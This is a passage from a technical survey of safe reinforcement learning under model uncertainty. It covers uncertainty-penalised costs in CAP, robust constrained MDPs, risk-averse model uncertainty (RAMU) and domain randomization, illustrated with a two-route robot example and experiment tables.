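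Since βu is an upper bound on the one-step error δ, the telescoping identity guarantees that any policy that meets the penalised budget in the model also meets the budget in the real environment. A poor training algorithm may therefore reduce reward, but any policy it produces that meets the penalised budget is still safe.

The penalty can also exclude safe policies. A policy whose penalties in the model have a discounted sum of P is certain to remain allowed only if its real cost is at least 2P below the budget. The same factor of two appears in MOPO's theorem.

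In the two-route example, a fall has a cost of 1 and nothing follows it, so the penalty adds directly to the predicted probability of a fall. The simulator predicts a probability of 0.04 for the short route, so a penalty of 0.08 raises the route's penalised cost to 0.12, and the robot may take it with probability 0.05 / 0.12 = 0.417.

| Penalty on the short route | Share of short crossings, q | Expected reward | Real cost (budget 0.05) |
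|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 0.03 | 0.714 | 8.86 | 0.071 |
| 0.06 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.050 |
| 0.08 | 0.417 | 7.67 | 0.042 |

The simulator's true error is 0.06, so a penalty of 0.03 is too small and the robot still exceeds the budget, though by less than before. With a penalty of 0.08, the robot earns a third of a unit less reward than the best safe policy.

### How much data the guarantee needs

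With few states and actions, a developer can calculate a valid u from the number of times n(s, a) that the data contain each pair. Ma and colleagues use

u(s, a) = √( |S| ln(4|S||A|/δ) / (8n(s, a)) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ now stands for the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, u covers the model's error for all pairs at once.

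Training produces many policies, each from a newly fitted model, and all of them act in the real environment. To cover K policies, Ma and colleagues allow each model a failure probability of δ/K, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. The value of u grows slowly with K, because K appears only inside the logarithm. On an 8×8 grid with four actions and δ = 0.05, covering 30 policies makes u 16% larger, and covering 1,000 makes it 30% larger.

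The proof contains a small error. It treats a distance defined by functions between −1 and 1 as equal to total variation, but that distance is twice as large. The guarantee still holds as long as costs are never negative, because the future cost then lies between 0 and β.

The main obstacle is the size of u. On the 8×8 grid, the formula for a single policy gives u = 8.9/√n. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the formula provides no useful limit for an action until the robot has tried it about 80 times in the same state. Reducing u to 0.01 takes about 800,000 tries.

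A penalty this large can leave no acceptable policy. Suppose the two-route robot's model gave the long route a penalty of 0.06 and the short one 0.08. Every mixture of the two would have a penalised cost above 0.05. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the same difficulty for pessimistic constraints in the early stages of exploration. Methods designed to guarantee safety throughout learning therefore tend to assume the developer already has a safe policy.

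Raising predicted cost where the model is uncertain also discourages the robot from visiting the places where it needs data. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) pairs a pessimistic estimate of cost with an optimistic estimate of reward, which gives the policy a reason to try unfamiliar actions within the cost budget. CAP has no such reward bonus, and explores more only when the weight on its cost penalty falls.

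### Finding a policy within the penalised budget

For small problems, CAP solves the linear program over occupancies. The penalty changes only the coefficients in the cost condition, so the program stays linear. On the 8×8 grid, the program has 256 unknowns, one for each state-action pair, with 64 balance conditions and the cost condition. Dividing each occupancy by the total for its state gives the policy's action probabilities.

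A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so CAP plans sequences of actions instead, using the constrained cross-entropy method. For a simulated runner, the planner works as follows:

1. Draw 500 sequences of 30 actions from a normal distribution.
2. Run each sequence in the learned model and add up its rewards and penalised costs.
3. If at least 50 sequences are within the budget, keep the 50 of these with the highest reward. Otherwise, keep the 50 with the lowest cost.
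4. Fit a new normal distribution to the 50 sequences and start again. After five rounds, the mean of the distribution is the plan.

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) point out in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that this planner normally treats the model's cost estimates as exact. CAP's penalty compensates for that, but the search can still return an unsafe plan. If too few sequences are within the budget, the robot acts on the least bad ones. The average of 50 safe sequences can also be unsafe. For example, if half pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it.

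The large version also has no valid u. For the runner, Ma and colleagues use the same estimate as MOPO, with five networks. For camera images, they use the variance of five networks' predictions of the model's next internal state. The text says they multiply this variance by 10,000, but the list of settings says 100,000, so a weight from the paper is hard to interpret without the code.

When a cost can only be 0 or 1, a network outputs a score that is positive if a cost is more likely than not. CAP counts a cost of 1 whenever the score plus the penalty is above zero. The two-route simulator's fall probability of 0.04 corresponds to a score of about −3.2. With a penalty below 3.2, CAP would predict no falls on the short route, and the robot would always take it. With a penalty above 3.2, CAP would count every short crossing as a fall, and the robot could take that route only one time in 20.

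### Learning the weight from real costs

Since the theorem's penalty is too large to use, CAP replaces its constants with an adjustable weight κ. On the grid, the penalty becomes κ/√n, and in larger problems κu. After each episode, CAP updates the weight:

κ ← κ + α(J_c − d),

where J_c is the latest policy's cost in the real environment and α is a learning rate. If the result is negative, CAP sets κ to zero. A policy that overspends makes the next one more cautious, and a policy that underspends makes the next one bolder.

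Suppose the two-route simulator keeps predicting 0.04, the penalty is 0.1κ, α is 5, and the developers measure each policy's real cost exactly. The table shows the first four policies for each of two starting weights.

| Policy | κ, starting at 0 | Real cost | κ, starting at 1 | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.077 | 0.93 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.064 | 0.87 | 0.039 |
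| 4 | 0.45 | 0.059 | 0.81 | 0.041 |

Both sequences approach κ = 0.6, where the penalty equals the simulator's true error of 0.06. Starting from κ = 0, every policy is over budget until κ reaches 0.6. Each update adds α times the excess to κ, so the excesses must add up to 0.6 / 5 = 0.12 for κ to get there. If each policy makes 1,000 crossings before the next update, that is 120 falls more than the budget allows. Starting from κ = 1, every policy is safe, but some reward is lost.

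A larger α reduces the total excess but can make the weight overshoot. In this example, the cost settles only if α is below 40. At α = 60, the cost keeps swinging, sometimes below 0.02 and sometimes above 0.09.

Measurement noise makes the swings worse, because in large problems CAP estimates J_c from a single episode. For the two-route robot, one crossing has a cost of 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise. With α = 5, a crossing without a fall would lower κ by 0.25, and a fall would raise it by 4.75. Like the adaptive conformal margin, the rule controls the long-run average provided κ stays bounded, but a single policy can be far over the budget.

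The rule is an integral controller, since κ is a running total of past excesses, although Ma and colleagues describe it as proportional-integral. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, show that the usual update of a Lagrange multiplier has the same form and the same weakness. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above its limit, so it is highest when the cost reaches the limit, and the cost then drops too far. They add a term proportional to the current excess and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. On a simulated four-legged robot, these terms damped the swings and sharply reduced violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the outside disturbances acting on the cost and corrects for them. Its tests were all in simulation.

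These improvements should carry over to κ, although it works differently from a Lagrange multiplier. When training runs inside a model, the multiplier responds only to the predicted cost, whereas CAP's κ changes the prediction itself in response to the cost observed in the real environment.

### Results on grids, a runner and a racing game

Ma and colleagues generated 100 random 8×8 grids with random rewards and costs, in which 20% of moves slipped in a random direction. Each method trained 30 policies in turn and collected 500 real steps with each.

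| Weight κ | Return | Cost (budget 0.1) | Policies over budget, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0 |

Without a penalty, about a third of the policies exceeded the cost budget, although the average cost over all grids was below it. Fixed penalty weights reduced both violations and return, because the same weight was too high for some grids and too low for others. The adaptive weight reduced return by almost nothing.

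The count of zero probably leaves out the first policy. CAP's first policies earned more on average than the best policies within the budget, which should be possible only if some first policies exceeded the budget. Ma and colleagues give the same explanation.

They also take the result as support for the theorem, but the experiment cannot have used the theorem's penalty. The 30 rounds collected 15,000 steps in total. Even if every step had tried the same action in the same state, γβu for that pair would still be about 7, against a budget of 0.1, so the linear program would have had no solution in any round. A much smaller penalty with a well-chosen weight kept the policies safe.

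The second test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The cost is the runner's speed, and the budget of 152 is half the speed of an expert trained without a limit. The comparison included two algorithms that do not learn a model. PPO-Lagrangian combines a widely used training algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, and FOCOPS corrects each policy update to respect the constraint.

| Method | Real steps | Return | Cost (budget 152) | Episodes over budget |
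|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100,000 | 670 | 98 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,437 | 151 | 108 |
| FOCOPS | 100,000 | 456 | 85 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 1,000,000 | 1,591 | 160 | 202.8 |

After 100,000 steps, the other algorithms had no violations only because their runners were still too slow to break the limit. They needed ten times as many steps and episodes to match CAP's return, so the share of episodes over budget is a fairer comparison than the number. That share was 1.7% for CAP, 10.8% for PPO-Lagrangian and 20.3% for FOCOPS.

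CAP started this test with κ = 1, which proved to be a safe value. When Ma and colleagues kept κ at 1 throughout, no episode exceeded the budget and the return was 1,093. Adapting κ raised the return by a third but led to 1.7 violations. With κ fixed at 0.1, 70 of the 100 episodes exceeded the budget, and with κ fixed at 10, the runner never learned to run. A developer who started at 0.1 could expect many more violations before κ rose far enough.

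Car-Racing, a driving game in which the policy sees images from above, was harder. Each step on which a wheel skids costs 1, and the budget is 0. Over 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes, CAP skidded in 93.3 episodes and FOCOPS in 172. PPO-Lagrangian skidded in 101.3, but it ended up hardly moving and earned a negative return. At the end of training, CAP still averaged 0.4 skidding steps per episode.

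With a budget of zero, CAP's update can never lower κ, because J_c minus the budget is never negative. Every skid therefore makes all later policies more cautious. κ was still low for much of training, since fixing it at 1 led to only 30.3 episodes with a skid. The fixed version earned a return of 6.2, compared with 21.7 for the adaptive one.

### What adjusting the weight cannot correct

A larger weight can correct an error estimate that is too small by the same factor everywhere, but not one that misses a danger entirely. If the two-route robot's recorded crossings contain no falls, its ensemble's disagreement is 0. κ rises after the first real fall, but κ times the disagreement is still 0, so the short route looks dangerous only once the model is refitted to include that fall.

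If all 2,000 recorded crossings were dry, as in the earlier example, a weight of about 26 would cover the error. But the weight can get that high only through real falls on the wet floor, and it would then also multiply the penalty by 26 everywhere else in the building, even where the model is right.

The update also removes the safety margin that a conservative model is meant to provide. Whenever the real cost is below the budget, κ falls until the cost reaches the budget again. A change in the environment or a visit to an unfamiliar room can then push the cost over the budget. Because the update relies on real costs, it cannot choose a weight for a policy that must be safe from the start of deployment. Ma and colleagues left extending the method to purely recorded data for later work.

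### Later methods

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, calculate the weight instead of adjusting it. They add λ‖σ‖ to the cost of each step, where σ is the model's uncertainty about the next state, and use the result to decide when a robot should hand over to a policy known to be safe. Their weight is

λ = C̄ × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √m)β/σ_w,

where m is the number of state variables, σ_w is the environment's own noise, and β is now the multiplier that turns σ into a strict limit. C̄ is the larger of the highest possible cost and a constant of the model. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, 17 state variables, β = 3 and σ_w = 0.1, λ is about 15,000. An uncertainty of 0.0001 would then add 1.5 to the cost of every step, so a weight with a proof behind it is still extremely cautious.

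Latyshev and colleagues' planner uses the highest immediate cost predicted by any of several networks. A single dynamics network predicts the state that all of them evaluate, so this method accounts for uncertainty about how dangerous a state is, but not about whether the robot will reach it. Instead of applying a fixed cost limit, the planner compares each plan with a separately trained safe policy. It accepts a plan only if the plan's predicted reward is at least as high as the policy's and its predicted cost is no higher. Otherwise the robot follows the safe policy.

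A stricter rule is to treat high uncertainty as failure. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) use the learned model to train a filter that overrides risky actions. The filter receives a reward of 1 for each step in which the robot is safe and the model's uncertainty is below a threshold. If either condition fails, the rollout ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), equal to the filter's maximum discounted return.

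In each state, the filter divides the possible actions with a straight boundary, allows only those on one side, and replaces any forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. For a motor that takes commands from −1 to 1, it might allow only commands above 0.5. Training favours the least restrictive boundary that works. As new data make the model more certain, the filter allows the robot more actions.

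The filter cut failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established safe algorithms, on both a cart that balances a pole and a simulated walker. The robot needs some real data to start with. Eisele and colleagues stress that safety carries over only if the model is accurate wherever it is certain.

The penalties so far also rely on the predicted cost being sensible where the model is accurate. CAP learns its cost function from data, and if the data contain no accidents, nothing trains the network to predict one anywhere. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) deals with recordings that contain no unsafe states. It supplies the missing information through a description of the constraint and aims for zero cost instead of a cost within a budget.

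Vignola and colleagues argue that tightening constraints in proportion to uncertainty often makes policies too cautious. In their experiments with a pendulum and with a pole on a cart, ignoring the uncertainty also failed, because policies that met the budget only in the average model exceeded it in the true simulator. They instead sample several plausible models and require the policy to meet a slightly tightened budget in every one.

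## Planning against the worst dynamics in a set

Instead of adding a penalty to one model, a developer can list all the dynamics that seem possible and require a policy to be safe under every one of them. This collection is the uncertainty set. If the only aim is reward, the result is a robust Markov decision process, which asks for the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π the smallest J_p(π) for any p in the set,

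where J_p(π) is the return of π under dynamics p. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea to 1973. Current methods build on work from 2005, when Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed how to solve such problems efficiently. A safety budget uses the largest cost instead, so C_p(π) must be at most d for every p in the set.

Suppose the engineers of the two-route robot know only that the probability of a fall on the short route is between 0.02 and 0.12. The worst case is 0.12, so the robot may take the short route with probability 0.05 / 0.12 = 0.417. This is the same policy that CAP gave with a penalty of 0.08, so the reward is again 7.67 and the real cost is again 0.042.

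The safety guarantee requires only that the set contain the real dynamics. The hard parts are choosing the set and finding the worst case in it.

### Solving for the worst case state by state

For an arbitrary set, even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Grand-Clément proves this using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a round trip through a network can visit every point exactly once. Any method that could always check whether a policy's worst-case return falls below a given value could also solve that problem.

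The usual way around this is to assume rectangularity. Each pair of state and action gets its own set of possible dynamics, and any choice for one pair can occur together with any choice for another. The search for the worst case then splits into many small searches, one for each pair, and the ordinary update of a state's value becomes

V(s) ← max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′) ].

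Each sweep over all states multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so 44 sweeps reduce it to less than 1% of its starting size when γ = 0.9. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a related algorithm, robust policy iteration, reaches the exact optimum in a limited number of updates. That number is at most the difference between the number of state-action pairs and the number of states, multiplied by a factor that depends on the discount.

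Researchers often describe the inner minimum as the move of an imaginary opponent called nature. Under rectangularity, nature's problem is also a Markov decision process, where the actions are the possible dynamics at each state, so the algorithms that find a good policy can also find the worst dynamics.

The inner search is simple for some sets. Suppose the set contains every distribution within a total variation distance of 0.1 from the model's prediction, and the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to next states with future costs of 0, 4 and 10. The worst distribution moves 0.1 of probability from the state with the lowest future cost to the state with the highest, which raises the expected future cost from 3.2 to 4.2. The increase is the distance times the range of future costs. Using the worst case over such a set therefore adds a cost penalty, much like CAP's γβu, but the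 penalty uses the actual range of future costs where CAP uses an upper limit.

### Dangers that cannot occur together

Rectangularity makes the problem solvable by allowing combinations of dynamics that may be impossible. Suppose a robot has to brake on a ramp and then turn on the spot. On a slippery floor, it falls with probability 0.04 on the ramp and 0.01 in the turn. On a grippy floor, its wheels catch when it turns, and the two probabilities are reversed. On either floor, the expected number of falls is 0.05, which meets a budget of 0.05. A rectangular set allows the slippery floor on the ramp and the grippy one in the turn, so the worst case is 0.08 and the planner rejects a route that meets the budget on either floor.

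How much this overstates the danger depends on how finely the set splits. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a robot stands at a junction with two doors, one open and one locked, and nobody knows which is which. The robot earns a reward of 1 each time it picks the open door, and it returns to the junction after each attempt. With γ = 0.9, a robot that knew which door was open would have a return of 4.74.

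If nature chooses separately for each action, both doors can be locked, and the worst-case return is 0. A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately for each state but not for each action. One door must then be open, and a robot that picks at random has a worst-case return of 2.37. If the same door stays open throughout, a robot with a memory can pick at random once, see the result and make the right choice from then on, for a return of 4.29. The standard s-rectangular methods don't find this policy because they also plan against mixtures of the two cases, including one where the open door is random at every visit and memory doesn't help.

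*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes another compromise, r-rectangularity, in which a few shared factors drive the transitions in all states and nature chooses each factor only once. If all the wet tiles in a building behave alike, a single factor can represent them. But Grand-Clément shows that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption under which the state-by-state method works, so developers cannot drop it altogether and keep the method.

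### When reward and cost have different worst cases

In a robust CMDP, the planner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those whose worst-case cost is within the budget. The two worst cases can come from different dynamics. For example, if high grip slows a robot down and low grip makes it fall, the planner evaluates reward on the floor with the most grip and cost on the floor with the least, even though no single floor has both properties. With several costs, each has its own worst case, as in the definition in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025).

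The usual way of handling a budget therefore no longer works. In an ordinary CMDP, once the Lagrange multiplier λ is fixed, reward minus λ times cost is just another reward, so any standard algorithm can find the best policy. In a robust CMDP, the same expression adds returns from two different environments, and neither dynamic programming nor the linear program over occupancies can handle this sum.

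Following the gradient, as most deep reinforcement learning does, can also fail. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with only two possible models. A small change of policy improves the objective in the first model and raises the safety cost in the second by the same amount. The two effects cancel and training stops, although a very different policy would be better overall. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and costs of at most 1 per step, each cost return is at most 10, and the policy at which training stops can be 1.7 worse on the combined measure.

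### The epigraph method

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues avoid adding the two returns together. Their method sets a target reward y and asks whether any policy can reach it within the budget. In terms of reward, it looks for the policy with the smallest

Δ_y(π) = the larger of [ y − worst-case reward ] and [ worst-case cost − d ].

If the smallest value is zero or less, the target is achievable and the method raises it. Otherwise it lowers the target. Each test halves the range in which the best reward can lie.

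For the two-route robot with fall probabilities of 0.02 to 0.12, the best reward lies between 6 and 10, so the first target is the midpoint, 8. Reaching it requires taking the short route half the time, at a worst-case cost of 0.06, which is over the budget. The next targets, 7 and 7.5, are within budget at 0.03 and 0.045, but 7.75 is over it at 0.0525. The range narrows toward 7.67.

The theorem for this outer search is sound. If the inner search finds the smallest Δ to within ε_opt, and the estimates of the worst-case returns are accurate to within ε_est, then after K tests both the loss of reward and any excess over the budget are at most

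2(ε_opt + ε_est) + 2^(−K)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, 20 tests bring the last term down to 0.0001. A slightly stricter budget takes care of the possible excess.

The proof failed at the inner search. At each step, this search improves whichever of the two terms is larger, so it never adds opposing gradients together. The paper claimed that this always leads to the best policy, which would have made the method the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP. An erratum now withdraws both the claim and the main result.

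Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues show that gradient training can get stuck at a poor policy, using a problem with two models and a single cost. In the first model, state A is next to a trap. Action 2 leads from A into the trap, at a cost of 1, but is harmless in state B. Action 1 is harmless in A and leads from B to A. In the second model, A and B swap roles. A policy that always takes action 1 never enters the trap, and its worst-case cost is 0.1 only because some episodes start there. A policy that always takes action 2 has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Taking action 1 occasionally in A lowers this policy's cost in the first model but raises it in the second, where action 1 leads from A to B, the state next to the trap. The same happens in B with the models reversed. Every small change therefore raises the worst-case cost, and gradient training stays near 0.505.

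Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard even when the set is rectangular. Unless P = NP, then, fixing the inner search cannot make the general claim true. With several constraints, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any policy satisfies them all. With only one, this is easy to decide, because the robust Bellman update can minimise the worst-case cost separately from the reward.

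These results rule out a fast method that works on every problem, but many practical problems may be easier. In the 2024 experiments, on small random problems with five constraints, the epigraph method quickly found policies that satisfied the constraints with a low objective value. The Lagrangian versions failed to do so in some settings. Gradient training also provably works in some cases, such as when each policy has only one worst model. Developers can ensure this by penalizing departures from a reference model in the search for the worst model. However, the bound on the number of updates grows with 1/(1 − γ)^18, which is 10^18 at γ = 0.9.

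The failure of the proof has limited consequences for safety because, with a rectangular set, a developer can compute the worst-case cost of any trained policy and reject it if that cost exceeds the budget. As with CAP, a poor training algorithm then reduces reward without compromising safety.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* does not rely on strong duality, the condition under which a Lagrange multiplier leads to the right policy. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats training as a contest between the policy and the dynamics. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) start with an agent trained in a controlled environment where violations do no harm, and make it robust there before moving it to the real one. Earlier guarantees for this kind of transfer required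 the safety-relevant dynamics to be the same in both environments. Zubia and colleagues prove safety when these dynamics differ, under an assumption they call mild, and their agents stayed safe in tests with changed dynamics.

### How large to make the set

A set that leaves out the real dynamics can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose the engineers are confident that the probability of a fall is between 0.02 and 0.06. They plan for the worst case, 0.06, and let the robot take the short route with probability 0.833. The policy's real cost is 0.083, well over the budget.

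If the set is estimated from data, we can calculate how likely it is to contain the true dynamics. A robust policy then performs at least as well as its calculated worst case with at least that probability, as Grand-Clément notes. Suppose the robot fell twice in 20 recorded crossings. With 95% confidence, the probability of a fall is at most 0.283, so the robot may take the short route only 18% of the time, for a reward of 6.7. If it had fallen 20 times in 200 crossings, the limit would be 0.142, and the robot could take the short route 35% of the time, for a reward of 7.4. The best safe policy earns 8, so the larger sample reduces the shortfall from 1.3 to 0.6, even though the observed fall rate is the same.

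Larger problems need more data for the same confidence, because the guarantee holds only if every part of the set contains the true dynamics. If 1,000 state-action pairs split an overall failure probability of 5% equally, as the models do in CAP's guarantee, each pair is allowed only 0.005%, so its part of the set must be wider for the same amount of data. If all the crossings took place on a dry floor, the guarantee does not extend to a wet floor at any confidence level.

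### Averaging the worst part of a distribution

Planning against the worst case gives full weight to the most dangerous model in the set, however unlikely it is. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) instead starts from a probability distribution over models. Its method, RAMU, replaces the worst case with a coherent distortion risk measure, which ranks the outcomes and takes a weighted average in which a worse outcome never has less weight than a better one. One example is conditional value at risk, which here averages the expected costs of the worst models instead of the costs of the worst episodes.

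The table shows the effect for the two-route robot if the probability of a fall is uniformly distributed between 0.02 and 0.12.

| Measure of risk | Fall probability used | Share of short crossings, q | Expected reward | Real cost (budget 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.120 | 0.417 | 7.67 | 0.042 |
| Average of the worst 20% | 0.110 | 0.455 | 7.82 | 0.045 |
| Average of the worst half | 0.095 | 0.526 | 8.11 | 0.053 |
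| Wang transform, η = 0.75 | 0.090 | 0.554 | 8.22 | 0.055 |

Averaging the worst 20% is safe here and earns slightly more than planning for the worst case, but averaging the worst half exceeds the budget. The cutoff is 40%, but the engineers could find it only if they already knew that the true probability was 0.10. The worst-20% policy would also exceed the budget if the true probability were above 0.11, which has a 10% probability under their own distribution.

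The last row uses the Wang transform, the measure from Queeney and Benosman's main experiments. It gives every model some weight, but more to the dangerous ones. Let g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The i-th worst of n outcomes then gets the weight g(i/n) − g((i − 1)/n). For five outcomes and η = 0.75, the weights are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06.

RAMU is still a form of worst-case planning. Queeney and Benosman prove that using such a measure is equivalent to planning for the worst distribution in a set of reweightings of the original distribution. When the measure is the average of the worst 20%, the set contains every reweighting that makes no model more than five times as likely. RAMU applies the measure at each step, with a separate distribution for each state-action pair, so it also assumes rectangularity and can combine dangers that never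 occur together.

One reason to measure risk at each step is that a plan chosen only for its total risk as seen from the start may no longer look best once the robot is under way. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2025) also uses a stepwise measure, and adds a worst case over all outcome distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance. It tests the method on investment portfolios, without a safety budget.

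### How RAMU works in practice

The equivalence spares RAMU the search for worst-case dynamics during training. It does not need a range of simulators either, because it generates alternative outcomes from the data of a single environment. For a recorded step from s to s′, it computes

s̃′ = s + (1 + x)(s′ − s),

where x is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2, drawn separately for each coordinate of the state. If the robot moved 10 centimetres, the alternatives range from 8 to 12. RAMU draws five alternatives, estimates the future cost of each with its critic, sorts the estimates and trains the critic towards their weighted average. It does the same for reward, with the lowest estimates first. The rest of the training algorithm stays as it was.

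The formula only stretches or shrinks movements that occurred. If a robot never slid sideways in the training environment, it does not slide sideways in any of the alternatives, whatever the range of x. Any effect the simulator leaves out is therefore also missing from RAMU's distribution.

Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU on five simulated tasks with a cart and pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. They trained each policy in one environment, then ran it in versions that changed the pole's length by up to 25%, the density of the four-legged robot's torso by up to 50%, or the length of the walker's torso by up to two thirds. The table gives reward and cost relative to standard safe training.

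| Training method | Policies within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, Wang transform | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Random simulators, varying the tested property | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Random simulators, varying another property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary that interferes with actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

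Most of RAMU's gain came from the altered outcomes. Taking a plain average over them raised the share of policies within the safety budget from 51% to 74%, and the Wang transform added another six percentage points. Training on random simulators worked about as well when the engineers varied the property that later changed, but hardly helped when they varied a different one. With RAMU, they didn't have to guess which property would change. Training with an adversary that controlled 5% of the actions and tried to raise the safety cost gave slightly safer policies, but a real robot could not safely train that way.

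Even so, one in five RAMU policies exceeded the budget. Queeney and Benosman describe their theorem as a guarantee of robust safety, but As and colleagues write that RAMU lacks formal safety guarantees. The theorem limits the average cost under reweightings of a distribution that the developer chose, and the method does not tie that distribution to the real environment. RAMU generates alternatives by stretching each movement by up to 20%, which is convenient but does not estimate how a longer torso changes the way a robot walks.

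## Randomised simulators with an added safety penalty

A developer with an adjustable simulator can vary the physics instead of stretching recorded movements as RAMU does. Domain randomization draws new parameters, such as the robot's mass or the floor's grip, for each training episode and trains one policy across all the resulting simulators. It is the standard way to prepare a policy for zero-shot transfer, in which the robot is deployed without any practice in the real environment. Used alone, it keeps only the average cost over the simulators within the budget. SPiDR ("Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization") also adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators' predictions differ.

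### From random textures to random physics

Early work randomised images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector only on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. The idea was that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look like another variation.

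He and Xu describe how researchers extended randomisation to the simulator's physics. In 2018, Peng and colleagues varied mass, friction, damping and delays in simulation, and a real robot used the resulting policy to push objects without further training. In 2019, OpenAI widened the randomisation ranges automatically as its policy improved, and a robot hand trained this way manipulated a real Rubik's Cube.

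Developers still choose the ranges largely by trial and error. A system called SimOpt adjusts them until simulated movements match real ones. Another, DrEureka, has a language model propose the ranges, and its choices have matched those of human experts. He and Xu leave open whether this is good enough where safety is at stake. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) points out that very broad ranges can include situations that no policy can solve, which makes training less stable and the policy worse.

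In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) analyse how much reward a policy trained across randomised simulators loses in the real environment. They assume that the real environment is one of the simulators, though nobody knows which, and that training finds the policy with the highest average return. Over an episode of H steps, this policy's return falls short of the best possible return by an amount that grows roughly with √H, so the loss per step shrinks as the episode gets longer. If there are finitely many simulators and any two differ clearly somewhere, the total loss grows only with the cube of log H.

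The policy needs memory to achieve this, because it must infer from past steps which simulator it seems to be in. The robot must also be able to get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. Without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. A robot that cannot get up after a fall violates the condition, so the theorem does not cover many of the accidents that a safety budget is meant to prevent.

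### A budget that holds only on average

With a safety constraint, domain randomization maximizes average return over the simulators while keeping average cost at or below d. Suppose the engineers of the two-route robot draw the probability of a fall on the short route uniformly between 0.02 and 0.12. The average is 0.07, so the robot may take the short route with probability 0.05 / 0.07 = 0.714. Its real cost is then 0.071, well over the budget of 0.05, even though the range contains the true probability of 0.10.

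This policy exceeds the budget in half of the simulators, those where the probability is above 0.07. The simulators with good grip make up for the slippery ones in the average, but the real robot works in only one building, which may be slippery.

A wider range does not help if its centre stays the same. With probabilities from 0 to 0.14, the average is still 0.07 and the policy does not change. As and colleagues tested this in a simulated car race, where the randomised parameter controls how fast the car can go. They widened the range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, keeping it centred on 0.5. With every range, the policy exceeded its budget in the test simulator.

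Sometimes no choice of range can help, because all the simulators share the same error. In the two-action example that As and colleagues use, the probability of ending up in the costly state is one percentage point too low in every simulator, and therefore in any weighted average of them.

### The penalised cost

SPiDR starts from the Wasserstein version of the simulation lemma, averaged over the simulators. Write ξ for a simulator's parameters, p_ξ for its dynamics and W for the Wasserstein distance between its prediction and the real outcome. The real cost return is at most

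average over ξ of [ C_ξ(π) + γL/(1 − γ) × average W(p_ξ, p*) ],

where C_ξ(π) is the cost return in simulator ξ, the inner average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits there, and L is the steepest slope of the real cost-to-go. As in CAP, the second term can become part of the cost of each step:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + γL/(1 − γ) × the largest W(p_ξ, p*) over all ξ.

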